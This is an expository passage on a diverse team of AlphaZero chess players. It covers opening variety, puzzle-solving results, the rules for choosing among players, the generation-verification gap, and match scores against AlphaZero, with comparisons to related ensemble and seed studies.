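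Zahavy and colleagues gave the team the same total number of training games as the single AlphaZero they trained for comparison, so each player played only a share of them. The larger version of the team had ten players and searched up to 100 million visits per puzzle position. Most of the detailed comparisons used a smaller version with five players and a million visits.

### Different moves and different knowledge

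The players did develop different styles. One castled later than the others and occasionally on the queenside, while another preferred to develop its king's bishop to g2. To measure variety in the opening, the researchers counted how many different moves the team chose in each of 3,233 known opening positions:

| Visits per move | Different moves per position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
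| 100,000 | 1.65 |

With one visit, a program in effect plays the move with the highest prior, and the players nearly always agreed on it. Variety was greatest at 400 visits, the budget used in training, and deep search then removed about two thirds of the extra moves. Strong play may leave less room for variety, or the diversity objective, which was fitted to games played with 400 visits, may lose its effect at other budgets. Either way, a designer who measured the team's diversity at 400 visits would overestimate it for a program that searches much more.

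Networks can also prefer different moves without making different errors. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared the priors of four AlphaZero networks trained from different seeds. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two networks gave the reply 3…Nf6 priors of 92.8% and 88.9%. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and strongly preferred 3…a6. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good. The same paper examined how human concepts, such as threats to capture the queen, develop inside the network, and found that the pattern held in a second training run. The seed can evidently determine which of two equally good moves a network prefers without changing much of what the network learns.

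### Finding a solution and choosing it

The main test used five puzzle sets: the Penrose set, the Challenge set, hard puzzles from the website Lichess, Hard Talkchess, and the Strategic Test Suite (STS), which tests long-term judgment. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved under "any player" if at least one of the ten players solves it, and under "chosen player" if the player that the program selects without knowing the solution solves it. None of the players trained on the puzzles.

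| Set (number of puzzles) | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Chosen player | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (1,088) | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The chosen player beat AlphaZero on every set, but these results come from a single training run of each program. Its lead on the Challenge set is fewer than two puzzles, and in the smaller version AlphaZero led on that set by 28.9% to 17.8%. The gain on Hard Talkchess is much more convincing. Stockfish 15, a leading conventional engine, still scored higher than the chosen player on all five sets when it had 20 minutes per move.

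The Penrose results are the most relevant to shared errors. On 24 of the 53 positions, none of the ten players got the value right. The smaller team did worse, with at least one of its five players right on 43.4% of positions, compared with 40.9% for AlphaZero. Rewarding players for unusual piece placement left most of these shared errors in place, whereas training on the positions themselves nearly eliminated them.

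Language-model researchers call the difference between the last two columns the generation-verification gap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of problems with at least one correct answer among K attempts, minus the share for which the system picks a correct one. On Hard Talkchess the gap is 6.6 points, so for about one puzzle in fifteen some player had the solution and the program chose another player. Adding players doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. More samples make a useful action more likely to appear but no easier to recognize (*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, 2026), and a vote can return a correct answer only if that answer is the most common one (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026).

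Zahavy and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a player. Every player first runs its own search, which gives each move a visit count N, a value Q and an exploration term U (the part of AlphaZero's search formula that favors moves with few visits). The rules then work as follows:

- **Visits:** choose the player whose search gave the most visits to a single move.
- **Value:** choose the player whose best move has the highest Q.
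- **Lower bound:** choose the player with the highest Q − U.
- **Gap:** keep all players whose best value lies within a small margin of the highest, then choose the one with the lowest value among them. The margin is the largest U in any player's search.

The puzzle scores in the table use the gap rule, which is meant to reduce overestimation. If three players value their best moves at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.30, and the margin is 0.05, the value rule picks the first player, while the gap rule picks the second. In practice the margin was usually small, so the two rules behaved similarly.

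The lower bound in this list subtracts U, a term from the player's own search that shrinks as a move gets more visits, whether or not the move's value is right. Despite its name, it is therefore unlike a lower confidence bound based on disagreement. For example, if a move has a prior of 0.5 and has received 900,000 of a million visits, and the search constant is 1, then U is 0.5 × 1,000 / 900,001, or about 0.0006. Even if the move is badly overrated, it keeps almost its full value.

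None of the four rules compares one player's estimate with another's evaluation of the same move. If nine players value their best moves at 0 and the tenth is heading into a trap that it values at 0.9, the value rule picks the tenth, and so does the gap rule if the margin is small.

Choosing a player by its reported value helps in ordinary puzzles, because a high value often means that the player has found a winning tactic, which search can confirm. Compared with always using player 0, choosing a player captured 58% of the possible gain on Hard Talkchess and 67% on Lichess. It captured none on the Challenge and Penrose sets, because search rarely reaches far enough to prove that a fortress holds. If the stronger side is to move, a player that wrongly evaluates the position as a win will also report a higher value than one that correctly evaluates it as a draw.

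The any-player score also needs some caution, since ten attempts will solve more puzzles than one even if the players are equally good at everything. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, using five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in training seed. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy was right at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem in hindsight covered 11.3 percentage points more than the best single copy. When they shuffled the answers randomly among the copies, the same calculation still gave an average gain of 9.6 points. The remainder was not statistically significant, although the test could easily have missed a real advantage of about five points.

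Zahavy and colleagues controlled for repeated attempts on the Lichess puzzles by giving the smaller team's best player as many separate searches as there were players on the team. The diverse team solved more puzzles at every team size and search budget they tried, so more attempts alone don't explain its advantage there.

### Matches against AlphaZero

The team also played AlphaZero from a range of openings. The table shows the team's score, counting a draw as half a win, and its corresponding lead in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale.

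| Player | Score against AlphaZero | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | 54.25% | 30 |
| Player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50 |
| Best player for each opening, in hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

All ten players beat AlphaZero, by between 21 and 30 points. Player 0 scored highest, but its lead over the next player was far smaller than the statistical error. Almost any player alone therefore achieved more than half of the team's 50-point lead over AlphaZero. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that all of them benefited from more varied training games and opponents. The rest of the team's lead came from specialization. For example, Player 0 did well in one line of the Benoni and relatively poorly in the Blumenfeld.

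The method of choosing a player differed from the one used for puzzles. For each opening, the researchers averaged each player's scores against AlphaZero in the other games from that position, out of 500 repetitions, and applied the gap rule to those averages. This gave a 50-point lead, compared with about 40 points for the other rules. The result shows that the players have real strengths in particular openings, but it relies on hundreds of games against the same fixed opponent, and a program facing a new opponent would not have such a record. An opponent that adapts could also learn which player to expect in each opening and prepare for that one.

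Choosing a specialist is easier when the phase of the game determines which one to use. *Checkmating One, by Using Many* (2024) trained separate chess networks for different phases and, with its best training method, gained over 100 Elo compared with an ordinary search. But if only one specialist evaluates each phase, there is no second evaluation that could reveal its mistakes.

### Separate seeds and a shared trunk

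A simpler way to get several players is to train AlphaZero more than once. Zahavy and colleagues trained three AlphaZeros and three of the smaller diverse teams from different seeds, then pooled each group. Both pools solved more puzzles as a result, so changing only the seed produces some useful variety in chess. The comparison can't show how much the diversity reward adds, because the AlphaZero pool has three players and the diverse pool, with five per team, has fifteen. A fairer test would compare fifteen separately trained AlphaZeros with the fifteen diverse players, though the AlphaZeros would require five times as much training.

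Separate runs would also remove a weakness in the team's design. The players share a trunk, so any feature it fails to compute is missing for all of them, and the label can only change how the network uses the features it does compute. Ensembles that shared most of their layers also failed in the robot mazes. The chess team plays varied openings, but its value estimates could still have a similar problem.

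Members with quite different designs may complement each other better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, saved a lost position by building a fortress against Stockfish. The paper's transformer network gave a draw a 76.3% probability without any search. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still gave itself a score of +7, when +3 means a win about 99% of the time. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. In an ensemble, the two would have disagreed sharply, but this is one chosen position, and disagreement alone wouldn't have shown which engine was right.

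As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the diverse-team experiment or trained an adversary against such a team. Several of the same researchers have since worked on generating puzzles. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) use rewards based on a chess engine's search statistics to train a generator to produce positions with unique and counterintuitive solutions. Such a generator could supply new test positions for a team of players, but unlike an adversary, it doesn't have to reach them through legal play against an opponent trying to win.
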